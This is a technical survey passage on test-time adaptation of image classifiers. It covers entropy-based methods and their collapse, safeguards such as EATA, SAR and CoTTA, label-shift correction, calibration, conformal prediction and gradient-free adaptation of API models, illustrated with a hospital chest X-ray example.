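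*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) compares the two kinds of label in a setting simple enough for proofs. The data come from two equally common classes, which form Gaussian clouds centered at μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of wᵀx. It makes the fewest errors when w points in the direction of μ, so adaptation should make the part of w along μ large relative to the perpendicular part.

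Under squared loss, hard pseudo-labels fail to do this. The target is always +1 or −1, and once the output reaches the target, the updates stop. Take the case without noise, with μ of length 1 and a small learning rate. The part of w along μ settles at 1, and the part at right angles never changes. If that part is also 1, w stays 45 degrees from the best direction. Such a classifier still makes no errors without noise, but with noise it makes more than it needs to. The conjugate loss is −½(wᵀx)², which has no target value at which to stop. With it, the ratio of the useful part to the other part grows at every step by the factor

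1 + η‖μ‖² / (1 + ησ²)

where η is the learning rate. If μ has length 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the ratio grows by 9% per update.

The failure is specific to squared loss. Wang and Wibisono proved that with logistic or exponential loss, training on either kind of label reaches the right direction in the noiseless case, though slowly. Conjugate labels did better in their simulations. The proofs assume unlimited data and a source model that starts better than chance. The classifier has no offset like β, so it always assigns half the images to each class and cannot collapse to predicting only one.

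### Why early gains reverse

Entropy minimisation tends to lose its early accuracy gains when run for many updates. Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates on each of many corrupted datasets. Accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, and the number of updates before the peak varied with the data. In more than 98% of cases, the embeddings formed tighter clusters both while accuracy rose and while it fell. The clusters at first stayed near the average embeddings of clean images from the same classes, but later drifted away. In the later phase, accuracy fell more where the clusters drifted further (correlation −0.79).

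The operator therefore can't use tighter clusters or lower entropy to decide when to stop. The distance to clean embeddings would be more informative, but measuring it requires source data. *COME* (2024) describes a similar reversal, in which the model's uncertainty drops quickly while its false-positive rate falls only briefly before rising. It proposes a more conservative form of entropy, based on a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, which lets the model remain uncertain.

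Two runs can also reach nearly the same entropy with very different accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, an entropy-based method, that differed only in their random seed. Both adapted to zoom-blurred images that arrived one at a time. One ended with an entropy of 0.247 and 45.1% accuracy, and the other with an entropy of 0.241 and 34.6% accuracy, so an operator who picked the run with the lower entropy would have picked the less accurate one.

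### How a model collapses

In the extreme case, called collapse, the model gives every image the same class, as in the last row of the table. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* when they ran Tent with a group-normalised ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, gradient size stayed stable. At severity 5, it suddenly jumped and then fell to almost zero as the model assigned more and more images to one class. They attribute the jump to certain noisy images that produce very large gradients.

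The gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1 because its factor p(1 − p) vanishes. A collapsed model is confident about every input, so entropy minimisation gives it almost no signal to recover, even if the scanner goes back to normal.

The stream conditions that distort batch statistics also make collapse more likely. When images arrived in class order, Tent reduced a batch-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 18.0% to 2.1%. With one image per batch, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Other kinds of normalisation help but don't prevent collapse. On a mixture of all 15 corruptions, the accuracy of a layer-normalised ViT-Base fell from 29.9% without adaptation to 16.5% with Tent.

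A long stream can ruin the model even with reasonable batches. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence without resetting the model. On the first corruption, Tent had an error of 37.2%, compared with 42.1% for re-estimating the statistics alone. On the last, JPEG compression, Tent's error was 90.4%, while the unadapted model and the model with only re-estimated statistics both had an error of 41.2%.

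Later methods try to prevent this by choosing which images to learn from, limiting how far the weights move, or restoring the source weights. Many combine these measures.

### Choosing which images to learn from

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu et al., 2022) introduced EATA. Because uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients, EATA doesn't update on images whose prediction entropy exceeds 0.4 times the maximum. With two classes, this leaves only predictions with at least about 92% confidence. Of the remaining images, EATA gives more weight to those with lower entropy.

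A further filter skips images whose predictions closely resemble the running average of predictions used so far. The aim was to save computation, but the filter also limits the influence of a class that dominates the stream. It skips an image when the cosine between the two probability vectors exceeds a cut-off, set at 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. These values would not work for the hospital. With two classes and an average prediction split evenly between them, every prediction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with the average, so either cut-off would exclude every image.

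On ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 5, Tent had 71.6% error with a ResNet-50. The entropy filter reduced this to 65.7% and cut the number of images that needed a gradient from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the similarity filter brought the error to 65.0% and the number of images to 19,121.

Entropy filters cannot detect predictions that are confident for the wrong reason. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduces DeYO, which adds a test that destroys the object's shape, for example by shuffling patches of the image, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If it hardly falls, the prediction probably rests on something other than shape, such as colour or background, and DeYO leaves the image out of the update. For example, an X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's text stamp might stay confident after the shuffle, because the stamp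 could remain intact inside one patch.

ROID weights images instead of strictly filtering them. It gives more weight to images with confident predictions and to those whose predictions differ from the recent average, which reduces the influence of a long run of healthy patients. It also replaces entropy with a loss whose gradient does not fade as predictions become confident, and trains the model to make consistent predictions on altered copies of an image.

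### Limiting how far the weights move

Filtering reduces bad updates, but many small updates can still erase what the model knew. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent through successive corruptions without resets, its accuracy fell towards zero after the first three, on clean images as well as corrupted ones. The full version of EATA therefore adds a penalty for moving important weights:

Σ ω (θ − θ_source)²

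Here θ is a weight's current value, θ_source its original value and ω its importance. To estimate ω, the software takes some images like those in the source data, uses the source model's predictions on them as labels, and averages the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. A weight with large gradients strongly affects these predictions, so the penalty term penalizes changes to it more heavily. With the penalty, accuracy on clean images stayed close to its original level throughout the sequence.

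The penalty needs unlabelled images from the original distribution. The experiments used 2,000, though about 300 were enough. Niu's group suggests finding them in the stream with an outlier detector, but a hospital whose new scanner affects every image may not have any. It could still use ETA, the version without the penalty, which adapts about equally well but offers less protection against forgetting.

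SAR (Niu et al., 2023) addresses the large gradients that remain after filtering. It is meant to keep the model out of sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the entropy steeply. SAR temporarily shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the entropy also stays low, so a single bad update does less damage. Capping the size of the gradients worked poorly because a low cap allowed almost no improvement and a high one let the model collapse.

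*Adapt in the Wild* describes a successor to SAR that also acts on the network's internal features. The method keeps a bank of prototype features and penalises redundancy and imbalance among features, because a collapse can begin before it shows in the predictions.

CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues, makes the targets more reliable. It keeps two copies of the model, a student trained by gradient descent and a teacher whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's. The teacher supplies the pseudo-labels and the final predictions, so one bad batch has only a small effect on either. If the source model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the teacher averages its own predictions over 32 altered copies of that image. After every update, CoTTA also resets a random 1% of the student's weights to their source values, which lets it train all the weights without drifting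 too far from the source model.

On CIFAR-10-C with the corruptions in sequence, Tent had an average error of 20.7%, slightly worse than the 20.4% from re-estimated statistics alone. The averaged teacher reduced the error to 18.3%, the altered copies to 17.4% and the random restoration to 16.2%. CoTTA also kept its accuracy in a longer test on street scenes, which repeated fog, night, rain and snow ten times. In fog, its pixel-labelling score was 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8. CoTTA needs more computation, because the altered copies require extra forward passes, and more memory, because it trains all the weights.

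### Restoring the source model

A reset undoes all the damage from earlier updates, but it also discards everything the model has learned about the new conditions. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, Tent's error was 71.6% when the model kept its updates and 85.4% when Niu and colleagues reset it after every batch. Re-estimating the statistics without gradient steps gave an error of 84.5%.

SAR resets the model only when the running average of the entropy falls below a low threshold, because a collapsed model has very low entropy. In a test where images arrived in class order, ViT-Base reached 47.6% accuracy with plain entropy minimisation, 53.1% after adding the entropy filter, 54.5% after adding the search for flatter minima, and 58.2% after adding the reset. Nearly all the benefit of the reset came from snow and frost, where the model had collapsed despite the other measures. An entropy threshold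 does not catch every failure, however. With a group-normalised ResNet-50, the reset did not change average accuracy, and the full method scored 22.5% on snow and 9.2% on elastic distortion, compared with 40.4% and 18.7% for the unadapted model. Another way to decide when to intervene is to use a separate monitor with statistical guarantees.

RDumb avoids the detection problem by resetting the model after every 1,000 updates. This is easy to implement, but a sensible interval depends on the stream. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day and updates the model once per batch of 64 would wait almost eleven months for the first reset. PeTTA instead monitors the model for drift towards collapse and adjusts the strength of adaptation in response.

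Fixed resets can also hurt a method that is already stable. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested ROID with and without RDumb's resets in nine settings with long streams of changing corruptions. The resets raised the error in all nine, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

### Results for white-box methods in 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the number of corruption types on which each method did worse than the unadapted source model.

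| Method | Average | Snow | Fog | Contrast | Worse than source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 55.5 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 32.6 | – |
| Tent | 59.6 | 54.2 | 2.2 | 67.4 | 2 of 15 |
| CoTTA | 61.6 | 68.8 | 71.2 | 9.6 | 1 of 15 |
| SAR | 63.6 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 62.6 | 0 of 15 |
| ETA | 65.8 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 0 of 15 |

Tent and CoTTA each collapsed on one corruption, which their averages don't show. Tent gained four points overall even though it made the model useless in fog. Without fog, its average would be 63.7%, about the same as SAR's. CoTTA's collapse was on contrast, and without that corruption its average would be 65.3%, close to ETA's. For a hospital with a single scanner, the chance that its own shift causes a collapse matters more than the average over 15 corruptions.

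ETA's lead is encouraging for a buyer because ETA needs only the model and the stream. But the ranking depends on the test conditions. In the class-ordered test by Niu and colleagues, which used a different ViT-Base with 29.9% accuracy before adaptation, full EATA reached 49.9% and SAR reached 58.0%. Neither comparison includes an attacker who submits images designed to corrupt the updates.

### When the source model has failed

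Weight penalties, random restoration and resets all rely on the source model being a safe fallback, which it may not be under a severe shift. An unadapted ResNet-50 has only 1.3% accuracy on the hardest level of CCC, a benchmark of continuously changing corruptions. Pulling the weights back towards this model with a fixed strength therefore moves them towards a model that is almost always wrong on the test data.

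*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* calls this "blind anchoring" and makes the strength of the pull depend on the source model's own uncertainty. For each batch, the software runs the frozen source model alongside the adapting one and computes

R = max(0, 1 − H_source / log C)

where H_source is the entropy of the source model's predictions and C is the number of classes. It multiplies the penalty on moving the weights by R. If the source model is fully confident, R is 1 and the penalty applies in full. If its predictions are evenly spread, R is 0 and the penalty disappears. The method also uses agreement between the two models to weight the adaptation loss, and R switches this off in the same way. On the hardest level of CCC, R was about 0.26, which weakened the pull almost fourfold.

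The method builds on ROID and adds an adaptive reset called ASR. Averaged over the three levels of CCC, it reduced ResNet-50's error by 1.05 points compared with using only ROID and ASR. The paper attributes only 0.04 points of this to the gate, through the terms that R controls, and about 1.00 point to other additions, mainly averaging the predictions for an image and its mirror image. A second experiment added increasing amounts of random noise to the source model's weights, and the method's advantage grew from 0.23 to 1.17 points as the source model got worse. But R fell only from 0.84 to 0.78, and the comparison included all the other additions, so this is also weak evidence for the gate.

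Resets have the same problem, but the gate does not cover them. With ViT-B/16 on the hardest level, ROID had 76.0% error without resets and 84.0% with ASR, close to the unadapted model's 86.6%. ASR helped the ResNet-50, whose source accuracy was even lower, so a poor source model does not by itself explain the result. In a further test, using an average of R to decide whether to reset brought the ViT's error down to 76.4%.

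The main limit, acknowledged in the paper, is that entropy measures only the source model's uncertainty. A confidently wrong source model has low entropy, so R stays high and the pull remains strong. When the experimenters built such a model by permuting its classes, the method lost its advantage. The hospital would face this problem if its new scanner added an artefact that the vendor's model confidently classified as disease.

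## Correcting outputs while leaving the weights alone

An operator can correct the probabilities a vendor's network outputs without changing its weights. For label shift, this correction is exact if the operator knows the old and new class frequencies and the model's probabilities are accurate.

### Reweighting by class frequency

Let p stand for probabilities in the source data, p′ for probabilities in the test stream, and q(y) for the new frequency of class y. Bayes' rule gives

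p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

p′(x|y) = p′(y|x) p′(x) / q(y)

Label shift leaves the images within each class unchanged, so the two left-hand sides are equal, and the right-hand sides are too. The ratio p(x)/p′(x) is the same for every class and cancels when the corrected probabilities have to sum to one. This leaves

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y)

Suppose the vendor trained the X-ray classifier on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, but only 10% of the hospital's patients have the disease. For an image with an output of 0.70 for disease, the formula gives 0.70 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.14 for disease and 0.30 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.54 for health. Dividing 0.14 by the sum of the two, 0.68, gives a corrected probability of disease of about 0.21. After the correction, disease is more likely than health only for images with an original output above 0.90. A hospital that fears missed cases more than false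 alarms may use a lower threshold, but it needs accurate probabilities to choose one.

### Estimating the new frequencies

The hospital may not know q(y), and averaging the classifier's raw outputs does not give it. Suppose a simplified classifier outputs either 0.9 or 0.1 and is calibrated on the source data, meaning that these probabilities match how often patients are ill. If half the source patients are ill, it outputs 0.9 for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If only 10% of the new patients are ill, it outputs 0.9 for 18% of images, and its average output is 0.24 instead of 0.10.

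Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, solved this with expectation–maximisation (EM):

1. Take the source frequencies as the initial estimate of q(y).
2. Correct every output with the formula above.
3. Average the corrected outputs to get a new estimate of q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

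In the example, the estimate falls from 50% to 24%, 16%, 13% and 12%, approaching 10%. The procedure looks for the class frequencies that make the observed images most probable. Saerens's group warned that it could stop at a local maximum, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later proved that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also global.

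The confusion-matrix method is older and uses only the predicted classes. A labelled source sample shows how often the model predicts each class for each true class. In the example, if q is the share of patients who are ill, the share predicted to be ill must equal 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). The observed share is 18%, so q = 0.08/0.8 = 10%. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations, μ = Cq, where μ holds the predicted shares in the stream, q holds the true shares, and C holds the probability of each prediction given each true class.

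*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that this works if the shift is a label shift, every class in the stream also occurs in the source data, and C is invertible. C is not invertible if the model cannot distinguish two classes at all. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling both the number of labelled source images and the number of unlabelled test images halves the paper's bound on the squared error. The bound is larger when classes are harder to tell apart. Small samples can give impossible estimates. If the model predicted disease for only 8% of patients, the estimate of q would be −2.5%, which implementations set to zero.

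Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on equally frequent classes. When the true frequency of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and to 93.1% with the confusion matrix method. Correcting with the true frequencies gave 94.0%. Without a shift, EM changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

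EM, however, depends on calibration. Suppose the example classifier outputs 0.99 and 0.01 for the same images as before but is still right 90% of the time. EM converges to 17% instead of 10%. The confusion matrix still gives 10% because the classifier's decisions have not changed. But the operator must still reweight the overconfident outputs, and Alexandari and colleagues warn that this can reduce accuracy.

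To fix this, they calibrate the model on held-out labelled source data before running EM. Temperature scaling divides the raw class scores by one constant, the temperature. They found that this often leaves the probabilities of some classes systematically too high or too low, so they also added a constant for each class. They tested this on retinal photographs, using 500 labelled images for calibration and changing the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. EM improved accuracy by 2.0 points without calibration, 2.2 with temperature scaling and 3.8 with the extra constants. They also recommend taking the source frequencies from the average calibrated output on the held-out images instead of counting labels, because with label counts, EM estimates a shift where there is none if the model is slightly biased.

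| Approach | Source class frequencies | Calibrated outputs | Labelled source sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frequencies already known | Required | Required | To calibrate, if necessary |
| EM | Required | Required | To calibrate, if necessary |
| Confusion matrix | To reweight outputs | To reweight outputs | Required |

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) relaxes the calibration requirement with a method called LEIP. LEIP first counts the classes of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the rest in order of decreasing confidence, correcting each with the current count before adding it. Because LEIP counts only the top class, the exact probabilities matter less. It estimated class frequencies more accurately than EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, but it still needs the source frequencies and a labelled sample to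 set its confidence threshold.

### When the vendor supplied only the model

A hospital without source frequencies could assume that the training classes were balanced, and there is some evidence that this can work. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested a classifier trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data on a more balanced stream. The method was more accurate than the unadapted model even when it assumed equal source frequencies, though it did better with the true ones. It also exploits the order in which classes follow one another, so this was not a test of reweighting alone. A wrong assumption can make outputs worse. If 10% of the vendor's patients were ill, as at the hospital, an output of 0.70 needs no correction, but assuming balanced training data would reduce it to 0.21.

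Both estimators also go wrong if the scanner changes along with the patients. Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and the new scanner cuts the share of ill patients the model detects from 90% to 50%. The model then predicts disease for 22% of patients, and the old confusion matrix turns this into an estimate of 15%, half the true figure. We cannot detect the mistake from the average output, because a change in the inputs can affect it in the same way as label shift. Saerens's group proposed a likelihood-ratio test for changed frequencies. In their experiment it flagged every shifted test set and none of the unshifted ones, but it assumes that nothing else has changed.

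The list of classes may differ between sites. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a class that could not occur under the target data's annotation standard. The frequency estimators tested there did not detect this, and the correction had to come from the patient group's documentation.

### Frequencies that keep changing

Flu cases rise and fall with the season, so a single estimate of q(y) goes out of date. Online methods update it as images arrive. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies the inverse of the confusion matrix to each prediction. In the example above, a prediction of disease gives an estimate of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 112.5%, and a prediction of health gives −12.5%. Neither is a possible proportion, but if 18% of predictions are for disease, the estimates average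 exactly 10%. The method uses these estimates to adjust the class weights by gradient descent. If the loss is convex in the weights, which Wu's group observed to be approximately true, the average error approaches that of the best fixed set of weights or falls below it.

A fixed set of weights is a weak standard when frequencies change a lot. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) therefore compares its method with a sequence of models that changes over time, but it updates the model's parameters and also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, avoid that assumption by keeping the model fixed and averaging the single-image estimates over stretches in which the frequencies seem stable. After T images, the main term in the extra loss, compared with using the true frequencies throughout, grows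 as

T^(2/3) V^(1/3)

where V is the total change in class frequencies. The extra loss per image is therefore about (V/T)^(1/3), which becomes small if the frequencies change slowly. The algorithm does not need V in advance, and no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. It does need the source frequencies and the confusion matrix. In experiments it often improved accuracy by 1 to 3%.

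*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) develops an online form of EM and finds a trade-off between how quickly the estimate converges and how precise it is. Simple averaging has the same trade-off. In the example, one day of 200 X-rays gives an estimate with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. A month of 6,000 X-rays reduces the error to 0.6 points, but an outbreak that began last week would barely affect the estimate.

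### LAME: similar images should get similar labels

LAME uses other images in the batch as evidence, and needs neither source frequencies nor a calibration set. For each image i, it takes the model's class probabilities q_i and looks for corrected probabilities z_i that minimise

Σ KL(z_i ‖ q_i) − Σ w_ij z_i·z_j

The KL divergence in the first sum penalises moving away from the model's output. In the second sum, w_ij measures how similar the features of images i and j are, so the objective rewards giving similar images the same label. The software repeats the update

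z_ik ∝ q_ik exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk)

for every image i and class k until the values settle. When the similarity matrix meets a standard condition (positive semi-definiteness), no step can increase the objective.

Suppose an X-ray has a 40% probability of disease and two similar images in its batch have 90% and 80%. With w = 1 for both, the first update multiplies the odds of disease by exp(1.7 − 0.3), or about 4, which raises the probability to 73%. The same update can also cause a rare case to be missed. If an ill patient's X-ray starts at 70% and its two closest neighbours are from healthy patients and have probabilities of 10%, its probability drops to 32%.

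Boudiaf and colleagues tested LAME with a ResNet-50 and settings they chose beforehand on separate validation streams. On streams that grouped images by class or by video, LAME raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average, and by 15 points on ImageNet-V2. On shuffled streams with corrupted or newly collected images and unchanged class frequencies, LAME did not help, and at worst its accuracy was about 0.5 points below the unadapted model's. This is expected, because in a shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, only about 6% of images share a class with any other image in the batch, so most neighbours support the wrong label.

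Averaged over seven test streams and five networks, LAME increased accuracy from 56.9% to 60.7%, while Tent reduced it to 47.7%. Tent's result partly reflects its sensitivity to settings. On the validation streams, settings tuned for one stream could lower its accuracy by up to 66 points on another. LAME also took about half as long as Tent and used about half as much memory. It starts afresh with each batch.

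### T3A: rebuilding the final classifier

T3A does carry information from one batch to the next. It keeps the feature extractor fixed but replaces the weights of the final layer, so it lies between output correction and adapting the model. That layer holds one template vector per class and scores an image by the dot product of the template with the image's features. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, rebuild the templates as follows:

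1. Start a collection for each class with the original template, scaled to length one.
2. For each new image, find the class that the original classifier predicts and add the image's features, also scaled to length one, to that class's collection.
3. Keep only the M entries in each collection with the lowest prediction entropy.
4. Use the average of each collection as the new template, and classify the image with the new templates.

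Moving T3A's templates towards the new data tends to make predictions more confident, but T3A minimises no loss, so it avoids the gradient steps that can make Tent collapse. In the T3A experiments, retraining only the last layer with labelled target data gave a measure of how much that layer could contribute. On VLCS, which combines four photographic datasets, this increased accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, close to the 84.7% from retraining the whole network.

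Without labels, the gains were much smaller. On four benchmarks that test models on a new image style, photo collection or camera location, T3A raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 68.6% to 70.1%. In a further test of ten networks, it raised every network's average, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Its main failure was on TerraIncognita, a set of wild animal photographs from cameras at different sites. Accuracy there fell from 41.7% to 39.5% for a ResNet-18 and from 45.8% to 44.6% for a ResNet-50, both with batch normalisation. Most predicted labels are wrong at such accuracies, which may explain the drop, but ResNets without batch normalisation started from similar accuracies and improved slightly.

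The experimenters chose M using labelled source data, which the hospital does not have. Iwasawa and Matsuo acknowledge that the classifier is hard to test thoroughly in advance because it can change at any time, and they suggest offline updates for sensitive uses. T3A also needs a fixed list of classes, so it does not extend easily to predicting a continuous quantity such as tumour size.

### More accurate but overconfident

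Adaptation can improve a model's decisions and still make its probabilities worse. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while average confidence rises from 65% to 90%, the model's overconfidence grows from 5 to 20 percentage points. Entropy minimisation encourages this because it raises confidence whether or not the prediction is correct. In the earlier example with four patients, accuracy was the same before and after adaptation, but average confidence rose from 75% to 98%.

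*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured this effect with Tent on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose steadily during the updates to three times its starting value, even though the type of noise never changed. Using EM to correct for label shift on the outputs of a model this poorly calibrated would give wrong class frequencies.

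Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence without changing any decision, because a temperature above one brings the class probabilities closer together but preserves their order. Choosing the temperature normally takes labelled data, but several papers from 2026 use the unadapted model as a reference. They mainly study vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify images by comparing them with text. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) takes this approach because earlier calibration methods for these models often reduced accuracy.

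*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) sets a temperature for each image. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than the unadapted one, the method raises the temperature until the two entropies match. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. With two classes, the final confidence is the lower of the two models' confidences. If the unadapted model is 70% confident and the adapted one 99%, the result is 70% for the adapted model's choice. This removes the confidence that adaptation added, even where better accuracy would justify it, and leaves any overconfidence the unadapted model already had on the new data.

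*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) applies temperatures during adaptation, to the predictions for several altered copies of an image. Confident predictions get a lower temperature, so they count for more in the average used as the training target. This changes the adaptation, so it can also change decisions, unlike rescaling the final output.

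### Prediction sets under shift

A hospital may prefer a list of plausible diagnoses to a single probability. Conformal prediction produces such lists, called prediction sets, and guarantees how often they contain the true label. For each image in a labelled calibration set, the software computes a score that is high when the model gives the true class a low probability, then finds the threshold below which about 90% of these scores fall. For a new image, the prediction set includes every class that scores below the threshold. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the prediction sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poorly calibrated. The guarantee no longer holds when the distribution shifts.

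One response is to enlarge the sets when the model seems uncertain. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this, designed for test-time adaptation. The method rescales the scores by a quantile of the entropy of the test predictions, but only if that quantile exceeds one. It would not change the sets for the hospital's classifier, because the entropy of a two-class prediction cannot exceed one. With more classes, an adaptation method that lowers entropy could stop the rescaling just as the model becomes overconfident.

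Another option is to calibrate on the new images, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. If the model is confidently wrong, its mistakes receive low scores, so the threshold is too strict and the sets are too small. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves lower bounds on the coverage of such sets, which depend on properties of the classifier and the size of the shift. In its experiment, coverage without adjustment fell as the shift grew, and a looser threshold improved coverage but made the sets larger. However, that threshold was chosen by assuming that the classifier's loss on the shifted data was known, and a hospital could not calculate this loss without labels.

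## Adapting a model reachable only through an API

Reweighting by class frequency uses only output probabilities, so a hospital can do it even if the vendor offers the X-ray classifier only as a paid web service. Clarifai, a commercial provider of image classifiers, charged $0.0032 per request when Zhang and colleagues tested it for *Adapting in the Dark*. At that price, classifying 200 X-rays a day would cost $0.64 daily.

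A user without access to the weights has to change the input to counteract the scanner's effect on the image itself. One option is a visual prompt, a pattern of pixel values δ that the software adds to every image before sending it to the API. In Zhang's experiments, the prompt was a frame 16 pixels wide, with 39,936 adjustable values. The user has to find good values without gradients or labels.

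### Searching without gradients

Zeroth-order optimisation estimates a gradient from the loss values alone. Suppose the loss is the entropy H of the API's predictions. The software draws a random pattern u, moves the prompt a small distance μ along u and the same distance against it, sends both versions, and computes

g = u · [H(δ + μu) − H(δ − μu)] / 2μ

If the entropies are 0.50 and 0.46 and μ is 0.1, the slope along u is 0.2, so the prompt should move against u. But this measures only one direction out of 39,936, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of 1/√39,936, or 0.005. Averaging over eight directions takes 16 calls and raises the cosine to only about 0.014. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ZOTTA*, observed the same problem with the roughly 38,000 normalisation weights of an image transformer, where the estimated gradients had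 a cosine close to zero with the true gradient and their size fluctuated far more than the true gradient's.

CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, draws a set of candidate prompts from a normal distribution, scores each one, and shifts the distribution towards the best. A standard setup has 28 candidates, so it needs 28 calls per image, which would raise the hospital's daily bill from $0.64 to $17.92.

*Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang et al.) compares CMA-ES with two random-direction methods, RGF and SPSA-GC, at 16 calls per image. The test used images from ImageNet-C at severity 5, with ViT-B/16 standing in for a commercial API. Only RGF improved average accuracy, from 55.5% without adaptation to 56.0%. Accuracy fell to 55.1% with SPSA-GC and 54.5% with CMA-ES. On the contrast corruption, CMA-ES reduced accuracy from 32.6% to 4.1%.

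The loss itself is misleading, so better gradient estimates would not solve this. A pattern that hides the lungs and makes the API predict disease with 99% confidence has an entropy of 0.06, while one that restores the right answers with 80% confidence has an entropy of 0.50. Minimising entropy therefore selects the first pattern. SPSA-GC had worked in earlier research where the loss used labelled examples and so penalised such patterns.

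### Forward-only search with source statistics

FOA adds a term to the loss that makes these degenerate solutions less attractive. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, insert three learnable vectors alongside the image patches at a transformer's first layer. This requires grey-box access. CMA-ES then searches for vectors that minimise

Σ H(p) + λ Σ ( ‖μ_i − μ_i,source‖ + ‖σ_i − σ_i,source‖ )

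The first sum runs over the images in the batch and the second over the network's layers. μ_i and σ_i are the batch mean and standard deviation of the features at layer i, and λ weights the second term. A prompt that made every X-ray look diseased would usually move these statistics away from their source values, which would raise the loss. FOA also shifts the final features by the difference between the source mean and a running mean of the test features.

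With the entropy term alone, FOA's accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped to 44.9%, and its calibration error rose to 36.8%, from 10.5% for the unadapted model. Accuracy was 63.4% with the statistics term alone, 65.4% with both terms, and 66.3% with the feature shift added. When Niu and colleagues trained the prompt with exact gradients instead, accuracy was 50.7% with the entropy loss and 64.6% with both terms, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the lack of gradients.

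FOA needed only 32 unlabelled training images to estimate the source statistics. With its search, processing 50,000 images takes 3,386 seconds, compared with 119 seconds without adaptation. FOA also works on low-precision models, reaching 63.5% accuracy with an 8-bit model.

Newer methods are designed to make zeroth-order estimates less noisy. ZOTTA updates only the layers whose features differ most between source and shifted images, and reached 66.6%. *FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) begins with large perturbations of the prompt and shrinks them as adaptation settles. On a smaller version of ImageNet-C, it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for FOA.

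CAZO, published in August 2026, trains a small adapter module inside the network, using the curvature of the loss to scale its random perturbations. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. The 20 largest eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives accounted for over 96% of the total. CAZO therefore makes smaller perturbations where the loss curves sharply and larger ones where it is flat, estimating the curvature from a running average of squared gradient estimates. With 40 forward passes per image it reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ordinary random perturbations of the same adapter. With four passes it reached 65.2%, below the 67.5% that ZOA, another zeroth-order method, reached with two.

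These methods suit a device that can only run a model's forward pass. They do not work through an API, because they add trainable values inside the network or change its weights, and they compare its features with source statistics. *Adapting Without Gradients* presents CASTER for frozen and third-party models, but it also relies on stored source class distributions.

### Averaging and cleaning inputs

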